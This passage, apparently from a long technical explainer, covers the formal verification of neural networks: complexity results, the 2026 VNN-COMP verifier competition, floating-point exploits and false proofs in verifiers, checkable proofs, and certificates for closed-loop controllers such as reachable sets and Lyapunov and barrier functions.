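The construction also works for clauses with three terms, the length at which formulas become hard to solve in general. A formula with k variables and m clauses needs only 2k + m units in one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-complete when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

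The example also shows where straight-line bounds fail. If we add the clauses "A or not B" and "not A or B", no assignment makes the formula true, and the largest value of F is 0. The line bounds still allow F = 1 at a = b = ½, because the upper lines put each absolute value at ½ instead of 0 and none of the four clauses subtracts anything. Splitting at a = ½ lowers the bound to ½ in both halves, which proves that F stays below 1. With many variables, a verifier may have to split an exponential number of times.

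Froese and colleagues proved that even approximating a network's maximum output to within a constant factor is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). So unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, any fast bounding method will give very loose bounds on some networks.

### What the worst case means for practical networks

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size, and those that encode logical puzzles may not resemble trained networks. It also does not rule out methods that are fast when few ReLU units are undecided. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. Units whose state is already known add no cases to check, so the number of undecided units is a better guide to difficulty than the total.

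Tjeng and colleagues measured both numbers for digit classifiers, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages per image.

| Network and training | ReLU units | Undecided units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
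| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The 500-unit network took almost seven times as long to verify as the one with 48,064 units. The two small convolutional networks have the same design, but one took nearly 40 times as long as the other, so training can make a network much easier or harder to verify. With 312 undecided units there would be 2^312 combinations, but the solver finished in under a minute on average because its bounds ruled out almost all of them in groups. These results are for small changes around given images, and many more units would be undecided over a larger region.

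Verification is also easier when a network has few inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n units in each hidden layer has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that checks them one by one. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far fewer than the roughly 10^90 on-off patterns but still far too many to enumerate. Froese and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do essentially better on every network, assuming a standard conjecture about how long logical formulas take to solve. Even with a single input, the problem is NP-hard if the network can have any number of layers.

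## What can current verifiers prove, and can their verdicts be trusted?

Exact verification may take exponential time on some networks, but current verifiers answer many practical queries in seconds. They can prove properties of small controllers over wide ranges of inputs, and of large image classifiers under tiny changes to particular images. But verifiers are complicated programs, and several have certified properties that were false.

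### From days to seconds

The oldest common test for verifiers is the set of 45 ACAS Xu prototypes that Katz and colleagues analysed. Each prototype takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles for its position and heading, and both aircraft's speeds. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

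One of the ten properties in this benchmark covers an intruder that is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The specification gives a range for each input and requires that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. A counterexample is an input within those ranges for which s₀, the score for "clear of conflict", is less than or equal to every one of s₁ to s₄, the scores for the four turns.

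VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original analysis took between seconds and days per query, and some queries never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query, and three verifiers still settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

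PyRAT, a verifier based mainly on zonotopes, proved each of the first 45 queries in under three seconds, excluding start-up time. Judging by their order in the results, these queries probably concern the same property that took Reluplex about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks. Faster hardware explains only part of the difference.

The 47 counterexamples are encounters in which a network's scores break a rule, not necessarily collisions.

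### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives a verifier 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for running out of time, and deducts 150 points for an incorrect result, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. The best verifier on each benchmark then gets 100 points and the others get a proportional score, so a benchmark of 12 queries counts as much as one of 1,080.

α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had in the two previous years. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage makes verification look a little easier than it is. Almost a third of the queries concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. It settled 91% of the rest. Its developers also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, and the entrants vote on which benchmarks to include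 there.

Many of the queries do not need advanced methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, runs a gradient attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting into cases. It settled 1,551 queries, or 46%.

The verifier vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 queries with no incorrect results. It combines most of the methods from the previous section. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Bak had already developed another verifier and helps organise the competition, so the result shows what an expert can build with such a tool. It is weaker evidence of what someone who doesn't know the field could build.

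### Why the number of parameters misleads

The table compares four benchmarks from the competition. Parameters are the network's weights and biases.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu controllers | 13,000 | 5 | Scores obey a rule throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label stays correct under small changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
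| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Label stays correct when one or more pixels change | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 has over 1,800 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its queries. One reason is that some of these queries let only a single pixel change, which probably fixes most of the network's units as on or off. Another is that a transformer multiplies variables together and uses softmax to turn scores into proportions, and both operations are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU.

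Success rates also depend on the choice of queries and the time limit. The transformer benchmark excludes images that were easy to verify or easy to attack, and allows 100 seconds per query. The VGG-16 queries had an average limit of 20 minutes. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of which network is harder to verify in general.

Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to verify than the other. Suppose the sum z entering a ReLU unit always lies between 1 and 2, so the unit is always active and outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z) + 1.5 also equals z, but it replaces that unit with two that can each be active or inactive. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks using this general idea to make them harder to verify. PyRAT settled 78% of the benchmark's queries, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

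Developers can sometimes make verification easier by reducing the number of inputs. In one benchmark, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. An image-generating network placed in front of the controller reduces the inputs to four: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine verifiers settled all 60 queries. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

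Proofs for image classifiers usually cover much less than proofs for ACAS Xu. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 queries, but a robot's camera moves much farther in normal use. The VGG-16 proofs likewise cover 18 specifications for selected images, so they do not establish that the network classifies other images correctly.

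No verifier proved any of the 45 queries in the traffic-sign benchmark, although its networks are small, with at most 1.8 million parameters. Many of their units output only −1 or +1, so a tiny change in the input can make an output jump. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the queries, and the other nine remain open.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make verification easier by taking it into account during training. Certified training computes bounds for the network at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve them. The competition includes image classifiers whose training reduced a mixture of two losses,

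L = (1 − a) × L_attack + a × L_bound,

where a lies between 0 and 1. L_attack is the loss on the most harmful image that an attack finds within the permitted range. L_bound is an upper limit on the loss for every image in that range, computed with interval arithmetic. The true worst loss lies between the two. Reducing L_bound favours weights that keep the intervals narrow and leave few units undecided, but too much emphasis on it costs accuracy. The mixture lets developers choose a compromise.

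Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, tested each network on 10,000 images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proves that no permitted change to the image alters the label. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict after 1,000 seconds |
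|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Getting certificates for changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, meant accepting a network that mislabels 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary networks mislabel well under 10%. The same design loses much less accuracy when the permitted change is 2/255.

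At 8/255, the certified accuracy is low because of the network, and a better verifier would hardly raise it. Only 1.34% of the queries ended without a verdict, so the network labels at most 36.83% of the images robustly.

At 2/255, the true share is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the network of normal width. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is lower. Kaulen regards this kind of verification as a growing bottleneck, because better training has limited practical use if nobody can establish the guarantees in a reasonable time.

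### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round the result of every operation. Networks commonly use single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, single-precision numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

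Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such errors into an attack on the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images to resist attacks, then left the networks unchanged and looked for images that contradicted the verifier's proofs:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted change altered its label. Scaling the brightness down by less than another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
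2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label.
3. They added random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding errors pushed the network's actual output over to another label.

The final image is within the permitted range, so it refutes the proof. Jia and Rinard attacked five implementations of the same network layers on CPUs and GPUs. Each implementation makes different rounding errors, so each needs its own images. A certificate for the exact function may therefore fail for the program that runs, and it may fail on different images on another machine.

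Few natural images lie so close to the limit, so these failures probably seldom happen by accident. But an attacker who can choose the input can search for them. Jia and Rinard also prove that borderline images exist for any continuous network that robustly recognises at least one image of a class and does not put every image in that class.

An attacker who supplies the network has an easier task. Suppose a network contains the term

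ReLU(100,000,000 + x) − 100,000,000 − x,

where x lies between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic the term is always 0, so it makes no difference to a proof. A computer that works from left to right in single precision gets −x instead. If the network multiplies this term by a large weight, anyone who knows about it can change the output by setting x to 1. Jia and Rinard demonstrated a different version of this threat by designing networks for which rounding errors inside CROWN itself led to wrong results. A company that accepts networks from outsiders on the strength of a certificate would be exposed to such tricks.

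A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Jia and Rinard note that some bounding methods do this, though extending it to faster ways of computing a layer needs more study. They also suggest using networks that calculate only with whole numbers, which avoid the problem.

PyRAT's developers state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that the tool accounts for rounding. In the 2026 report, they limit this claim to CPUs. PyRAT's 2026 entry ran on a machine with a GPU, so it is unclear how many of its proofs that year account for rounding.

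Another approach is to verify a network's code instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. Verifying code is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but these networks are far smaller than VGG-16.

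### False proofs

Ordinary programming errors can also make a verifier unsound, and competitions do not reliably expose them. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check for a proof. They don't know the right answer to most queries, so a verifier loses points for a false proof only if another entrant finds a valid counterexample.

SobolBox shows how much this rule can miss. It tries many inputs, searches near those that give the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. SobolBox nevertheless settled 157 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries without a penalty. For 115 of them it reported that the property held, which is correct as far as anyone knows, but SobolBox did not prove it.

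At VNN-COMP 2023, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every query in the vision-transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound. No entrant had found a counterexample, so the scoring did not reveal the error. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) explains that Marabou passed these queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report no solution for queries that should have had counterexamples.

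A similar result in 2026 deserves suspicion. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, however, ACT settled only 49 queries, while α,β-CROWN settled 160. ACT may have a good method for transformers, but the benchmark cannot confirm this. Its makers had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, so few known counterexamples remained to expose a false proof.

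Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to catch false proofs. They trained 26 networks and planted 206 counterexamples in them. For each counterexample, they chose a random point within the permitted range around an input and trained the network to mislabel that point. At the same time, they trained the network on attacks so that it would label other points in the range correctly.

The two aims conflict, so Zhou and colleagues adjusted the training in two ways. They stopped pushing up the wrong label's score once it led by a small margin, because a larger lead would make the planted point easier to find. They also trained on attacks from several recent rounds, because training only on the newest attack tended to undo earlier progress. They then discarded every query whose planted point a stronger attack could find. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of the remaining queries is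 wrong. The benchmark exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The 2026 competition included a 60-query version of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN settled 59 queries correctly and got one wrong, its only incorrect result in the main track. Vibecheck settled 53 and made no errors, while NeuralSAT settled 27 and made eight errors. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the queries, so the best search methods can now find many of the planted points, and the benchmark will need harder ones to remain useful.

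Another benchmark has answers that are known by construction. Edoardo Manino built it by turning 100 logical formulas, 50 of which have a solution, into networks in much the same way as Sälzer and Lange. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and two other verifiers answered all 100 correctly, which is good evidence against errors in their code for simple ReLU networks. The benchmark does not test the code for transformers, where Marabou failed.

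### How many results were incorrect?

In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, two for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five verifiers, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, which explains at least part of the 955. The sentence-classifier benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's errors and 54 of nnenum's. Such clusters suggest that each program has one or two faults rather than dozens.

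The rules for counterexamples also became stricter in 2026. Earlier competitions had accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, to allow for rounding. One verifier could therefore prove a property, another could submit a counterexample just outside the range, and both could get full points. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the range. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not penalise verifiers that had reported a proof.

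### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers output their proofs so that a separate, much simpler program can check them. For example, in the absolute-value network from the previous section, the case where unit 1 is active requires y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. Combining these conditions gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible.

By Farkas' lemma, such a combination exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. For each case, the verifier can therefore record the number to multiply each inequality by before adding them up. The checker redoes the additions and confirms that the cases cover all possibilities, without repeating the search or relying on the software that found the numbers.

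The checker could also contain bugs, but it is small enough to verify formally. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them, and proved it sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). With such a checker, an error in the verifier can lead to a rejected proof but not to a false certificate, provided the checker receives the right network and specification.

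VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot check most others. The proofs can also become very long because they need an entry for every case into which the verifier split the query. A checked proof about exact arithmetic also does not rule out that rounding could break the property when the network runs.

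## Can a proof cover a controller that acts over time?

A controller runs in a closed loop, where each output changes the system it steers and the system then supplies the next input. The proofs described so far cover one output at a time, but a controller can satisfy the proven property at every step and still fail over many steps.

For example, a collision-avoidance network could satisfy Katz and colleagues' property by never outputting "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, but still alternate between strong left and strong right turns. The aircraft would then fly roughly straight into the intruder.

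The same problem appears in a system whose state is a single number x, which the controller should bring to 0. At each step,

next x = 1.2x + u.

Left alone, x grows by 20% a step. The controller's output is u = −x, except that its motor cannot push harder than 1 in either direction, so u stays between −1 and 1. A network with two ReLU units computes this rule exactly:

u = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x) − 1.

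A verifier could prove that u always pushes x towards 0 and stays within the motor's limits, whatever the value of x, but this would not guarantee that x reaches 0. From x = 5.1, the state grows to 9.6 in 21 steps and never comes back. From x = 4.9, it falls to 0.4 in the same time and then settles at 0. At x = 5, the strongest push exactly cancels the growth. The region of attraction is therefore every x between −5 and 5. The network alone is not enough to determine this region, because it also depends on the growth factor 1.2.

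### Reachable sets

For a set X₀ of starting states, the reachable set Xₜ contains every state the system could be in after t steps. Write f(x, u) for the next state from state x under control input u, and π for the policy, so that one step of the closed loop is g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Then X₁ contains g(x) for every x in X₀, X₂ contains g(x) for every x in X₁, and so on. The system is safe for T steps if none of the sets from X₀ to X_T contains an unsafe state.

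Li and colleagues note that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable when the physics is nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. Tools therefore compute larger sets that contain the true ones, which is sound but incomplete.

Careless interval arithmetic makes the sets far too large. For x between 0 and 1 in the example, 1.2x lies between 0 and 1.2, and u lies between −1 and 0. Adding the two ranges gives next states from −1 to 1.2, although the true next state is 0.2x, which lies between 0 and 0.2. The error arises because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, as it did with the absolute-value network. After four steps, the true range is 0 to 0.0016, but the computed range is about −5.4 to 5.7, which includes states from which the system would run away. Straight-line bounds avoid the error here because they keep u as −x, which combines with 1.2x to give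 0.2x.

Boxes also lose information about shape. Suppose a system with two state variables turns a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. The next step turns that whole box, so the area doubles again. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect.

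*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reduces both errors by carrying a formula from step to step instead of a box. The formula is a simple polynomial plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. Shen and Chou bounded the motion of six linked quadrotors (drones with four rotors), with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. The calculation took about 0.2 seconds on a graphics processor. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times the size of those that 100,000 simulated flights covered.

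Two seconds is a short flight, however. Shen and Chou also tested a single quadrotor with a neural controller for up to five times the usual duration, and the computed set became infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the starting set into parts reduced this share to 24%.

Another method, from *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025), scores every state by its distance from failure, with zero or less meaning that the system has failed. For each starting state, it computes the lowest score that the worst possible errors could force within a fixed time. A starting state is safe if this lowest score is above zero. The method computes these scores over a grid of states, stepping backwards from the final time.

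On a simulated rover with a neural controller, NNV 2.0, a popular set-based tool, computed an unsafe region 1.9 times as large as the grid method's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The grid method avoids the wrapping effect because it never has to enclose a set in a simple shape, but its accuracy depends on how fine the grid is.

### Lyapunov functions

A reachable-set calculation covers only the steps that someone has computed. A Lyapunov function can cover unlimited time. It assigns each state a kind of energy, V(x), that runs down to zero at the target. For a system that moves in steps and has its target at 0, Li and colleagues give these conditions on a set S of states:

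- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number above 0.
- S is forward invariant, meaning that the system never moves from a state in S to one outside it.

The energy then falls by at least the fraction κ at every step, so the state approaches the target, and all of S belongs to the region of attraction. Because each condition involves at most one step, a verifier can check it like any other property by treating V, the physics and the controller as one large function. For continuous-time systems, the energy's rate of change must be at most −κV(x).

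In the example, V(x) = x² works. When |x| is at most 1, the next state is 0.2x and the energy falls by 96%. When |x| is between 1 and 5, the next state has size 1.2|x| − 1, which is less than |x|. So the energy falls exactly when 0 < |x| < 5. On the interval |x| ≤ 4, it falls by the smallest fraction at the ends, from 16 to 14.44, so κ = 0.0975 works on the whole interval. The fraction shrinks to zero as |x| approaches 5, so no single κ works on the whole region of attraction, though one exists for |x| ≤ c whenever c < 5.

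The state can leave the box that the verifier checked even as its energy falls. For example, if the energy is V = x₁² + 100x₂² and both variables lie between −2 and 2 in the box, a step from (0, 1) to (9, 0) lowers the energy from 100 to 81 but lands far outside the box, where the energy might rise again. Li and colleagues therefore certify only states in the box whose energy is below some level ρ, and also require the next state to be in the box. With ρ = 4, every certified state has |x₂| below 0.2, which excludes (0, 1).

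Verifiers also have trouble close to the target, where the energy is already almost as low as it can go. At x = 0.001 in the example, it falls by less than a millionth, so a bound that is off by a millionth cannot confirm that it falls at all. To avoid this problem, proofs often exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. They can then show that the state gets close to the target, but not that it settles exactly there.

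Disturbances shrink the region that anyone can certify. Suppose a gust of wind can add up to 0.5 to the next x in either direction. For x above 1, the worst next state is 1.2x − 0.5, which is at most x only if x ≤ 2.5. The largest interval the state cannot leave is therefore |x| ≤ 2.5, half as wide as before.

Li and colleagues give a general condition for this case. After each step, the energy must be at most (1 − κ)V(x) plus an amount that depends on the disturbance and never exceeds v. The state then stays below the energy level ρ if v/κ ≤ ρ, because the energy lost at that level, κρ, offsets the most a disturbance can add. For the example with V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.2 and v = 0.5, this gives ρ = 2.5, which is the exact answer. The state no longer settles at 0, since steady gusts can hold it at 0.625 forever.

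### Barrier functions

Some safety requirements, such as keeping a vehicle on the road, do not require the system to settle at a target. A barrier function h(x) is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside it. For a system that moves continuously, Li and colleagues require the rate of change of h to be at least −αh(x) at every state in the set, for some α above 0. Far from the edge of the set, where h is large, the state may move towards the edge quickly. It has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge, where h is 0, it may not move outwards.

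For a system that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is h(next x) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with α between 0 and 1. In the example with gusts, h(x) = 2.5 − |x| satisfies this condition with α = 0.2. For instance, at x = 2, h is 0.5, and the worst gust takes x to 1.9, where h is 0.6.

A barrier function requires less than a Lyapunov function, since the state has to stay inside a set but need not converge. The controller must be able to keep the state in that set, however. Suppose the system is unsafe only when |x| > 3, but a gust can push x from 3 to 3.1. Then the set |x| ≤ 3 has no barrier function, and the designer has to find a smaller set inside it.

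A control barrier function only requires that, at every state in the set, at least one permitted action satisfies the condition. If the action enters the physics linearly and the permitted actions form a box, a verifier needs to test only the corners of the box. This test does not show that the network outputs a suitable action, but engineers use control barrier functions to build runtime filters that can replace the network's action.

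### Learning the controller and its certificate together

A formula as simple as x² often fails for a trained controller, and the controller may have no certificate that a verifier can confirm. Researchers therefore train a second network to compute V alongside the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, follow these steps:

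1. They train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller, because training both networks together from random weights often fails.
2. They train V for this controller and then train both networks together. The loss at a state x is ReLU(V(next x) − V(x) + δ), which is zero once the energy falls by at least δ.
3. During training, a gradient search looks for states where the energy fails to fall and adds them to the training data.
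4. A verifier divides the region into cells and computes an upper limit on V(next x) − V(x) in each. If every limit is negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise, training resumes with the violations that the verifier found.

One of their designs, the PLNet, makes V positive by construction, so the verifier only has to check that V falls. The PLNet sets V to half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network that multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2.

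They tested the method on simulations of a pendulum that a motor balances upright and a vehicle that follows a circular path. Each system has two state variables. The table compares the average areas certified over five runs with the PLNet and with a quadratic formula, the two-variable counterpart of x². Areas are in the units of the two variables. "After expansion" means they extended the verified region outwards ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring failed.

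| System | Energy function | Certified area | After expansion | Total time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Vehicle | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Vehicle | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

For the pendulum, the verifier first proved that the energy falls everywhere in a square of area 576 except in a small neighbourhood of the target. Only an area of 132 within the square is certified, because a state starting elsewhere in the square might leave it before settling.

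After expansion, the neural function certified about 2.5 times as much as the quadratic for the pendulum but less than half as much for the vehicle, so a learned certificate is not always better than a simple formula. The pendulum is also an easy case because its motor can exert 6 newton metres of torque and gravity exerts at most 0.74, so the motor could lift it from any position.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certifies a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables: three each for position, velocity and angles, and one for thrust. The certificate is a learned measure of the distance between states. Under this measure, any two flights that start a distance d apart are at most e^(−0.1t) × d apart after t seconds, so this limit halves about every seven seconds. The controller can therefore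 follow a moving reference path instead of only returning to one target.

Harapanahalli and colleagues built the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so the proof was complete as soon as the loss reached zero. Training and certification took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. Along each axis, the certified region covers positions up to 10 metres from the centre and speeds up to 5 metres a second. It also covers tilts up to 22.5 degrees.

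The way the condition was written also affected the proof. In a small example, one version of a formula gave a range from −5.75 to 1.5, and an algebraically equal version gave −5 to 0. Only the second range proves that the quantity is never positive, as the certificate requires.

The guarantee is weaker than the size of the region suggests. Two flights are guaranteed to approach each other only while both flights and the shortest path between them stay inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that flights stay inside, and in simulation some left, though the controller brought them back. For a quadrotor that should hover at the centre, their simplest bound guarantees success only from within about 6 centimetres of the target, even if only its position is off. The true distance is probably much larger, but finding it would require a difficult search for shortest paths under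 the learned measure.

Li and colleagues report that a controller for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions took a fifth as long to verify when they built bounds into its training loss as when they trained it on counterexamples.

### A camera in the loop

The methods so far assume that the controller knows the state. An aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway has to estimate its position from images, and no simple equation gives the image the camera will record at a given position.

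The taxiing benchmark in the previous section avoids this problem with an image-generating network G, which turns the aircraft's state x and a few numbers z into an image. One step of the loop becomes f(x, π(G(x, z))), and a verifier can bound this for every z in a chosen range. But if G never produces images of a wet runway or a strong shadow, the proof doesn't cover those conditions, and an aircraft that meets them could still leave the runway.

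Lin and colleagues model only the error that results from using images, not the images themselves. They assume that the controller always receives the true state plus the worst possible error within fixed bounds. To choose the bounds, they measured how far an image network misjudged the aircraft's sideways position and heading on test images from a flight simulator. The aircraft moves at 5 metres a second and fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline.

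Lin and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds, using error bounds wide enough to cover 99.68% of the test errors. Each calculation took at most two seconds. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller could fail, but they found other controller settings that remained safe. A controller that reacted too strongly to the aircraft's estimated sideways position could steer it off the runway, and one that reacted too strongly to the estimated heading could let it drift off while the estimate showed it as aligned.

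The 99.68% figure is the share of image errors that fell within the bounds, not the probability of staying on the runway. If the camera supplied ten images a second with independent errors, there would be about a 47% chance of at least one error outside the bounds in 20 seconds. But a single bad image would hardly move a slow aircraft off course, and the proof already allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. A greater concern is that a camera on a real runway may produce errors that the simulator's images did not.

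Random testing would be a poor substitute for the proof. For another version of the rover, Lin and colleagues took each state on a grid and simulated 10,000 runs from it with random errors. These runs missed many unsafe starting states that the backward calculation found, probably because random errors partly cancel out instead of consistently pushing in the same direction, as the worst errors do.

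### Unlimited time and many state variables

If both the physics and the controller are made of linear pieces, running the control loop for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to evaluating a larger ReLU network, so a complete verifier will eventually reach a verdict. Over unlimited time, no algorithm can decide for every such loop whether it will ever reach an unsafe state, because such loops can run any computer program.

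One state variable can store a string of zeros and ones as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for each zero and 3 for each one. Dividing the fraction by 4 and adding ¼ or ¾ puts a new symbol at the front. To read the first symbol of a fraction x, the loop computes 4x − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. ReLU units can do all of this, and two such strings with a few control variables are enough to run any program. A method that could always determine whether the loop reaches a given region could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

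Proofs for particular controllers remain possible. A Lyapunov or barrier function, once found and checked, proves that a controller is stable or safe for all time, but failing to find one doesn't show that the controller is unstable or unsafe. The construction also needs numbers with unlimited digits, which the slightest noise would corrupt. For real machines, the number of state variables is probably the bigger obstacle to a proof.

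Lin and colleagues' grid for the taxiing aircraft had 101 points along each of three variables, or about a million points. A grid with 101 points along each of ten variables would have about 10^20. Harapanahalli and colleagues' system had ten variables, but they divided their region along only two of them, into 100 parts. Checking each part still involves 2^n cases for n variables, which is 1,024 cases for ten variables and about a billion for 30.

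Shen and Chou's method could handle 72 variables because the memory it needs grows only with the square of the number of variables. But it covers a limited time, and its accuracy depends on the system being controlled. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand's position along one axis was 0.84 wide after 100 steps, compared with 0.48 in simulations. Splitting the set of starting states into 512 parts narrowed the computed range only to 0.74.

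### When the machine differs from the model

A closed-loop proof applies to the equations that model the machine. If the true growth factor in the example were 1.3 instead of 1.2, the region of attraction would end at about 3.33 instead of 5. The earlier certificate for |x| ≤ 4 would be false, because the state would go from 4 to 4.2, and the proof would not reveal the error.

An engineer who knows that the factor might be as high as 1.3 can treat the difference, 0.1x, as a disturbance. For |x| ≤ 3.33, the disturbance is at most 0.333 in magnitude, and the condition for disturbances then certifies exactly that interval. The certified region is smaller as a result, and the engineer still has to know how large the error can be.

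A model can also be wrong when all its constants are right. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's proof covers a pendulum that moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, with the pull of gravity fixed during each step. After expansion, the verified region reaches speeds of about 28 radians a second on average. At that speed, the pendulum turns about 80 degrees in one step, and the real pull of gravity would change considerably during the turn. In Harapanahalli and colleagues' model, a quadrotor can change its tilt as fast as the controller commands, which no real motor allows.

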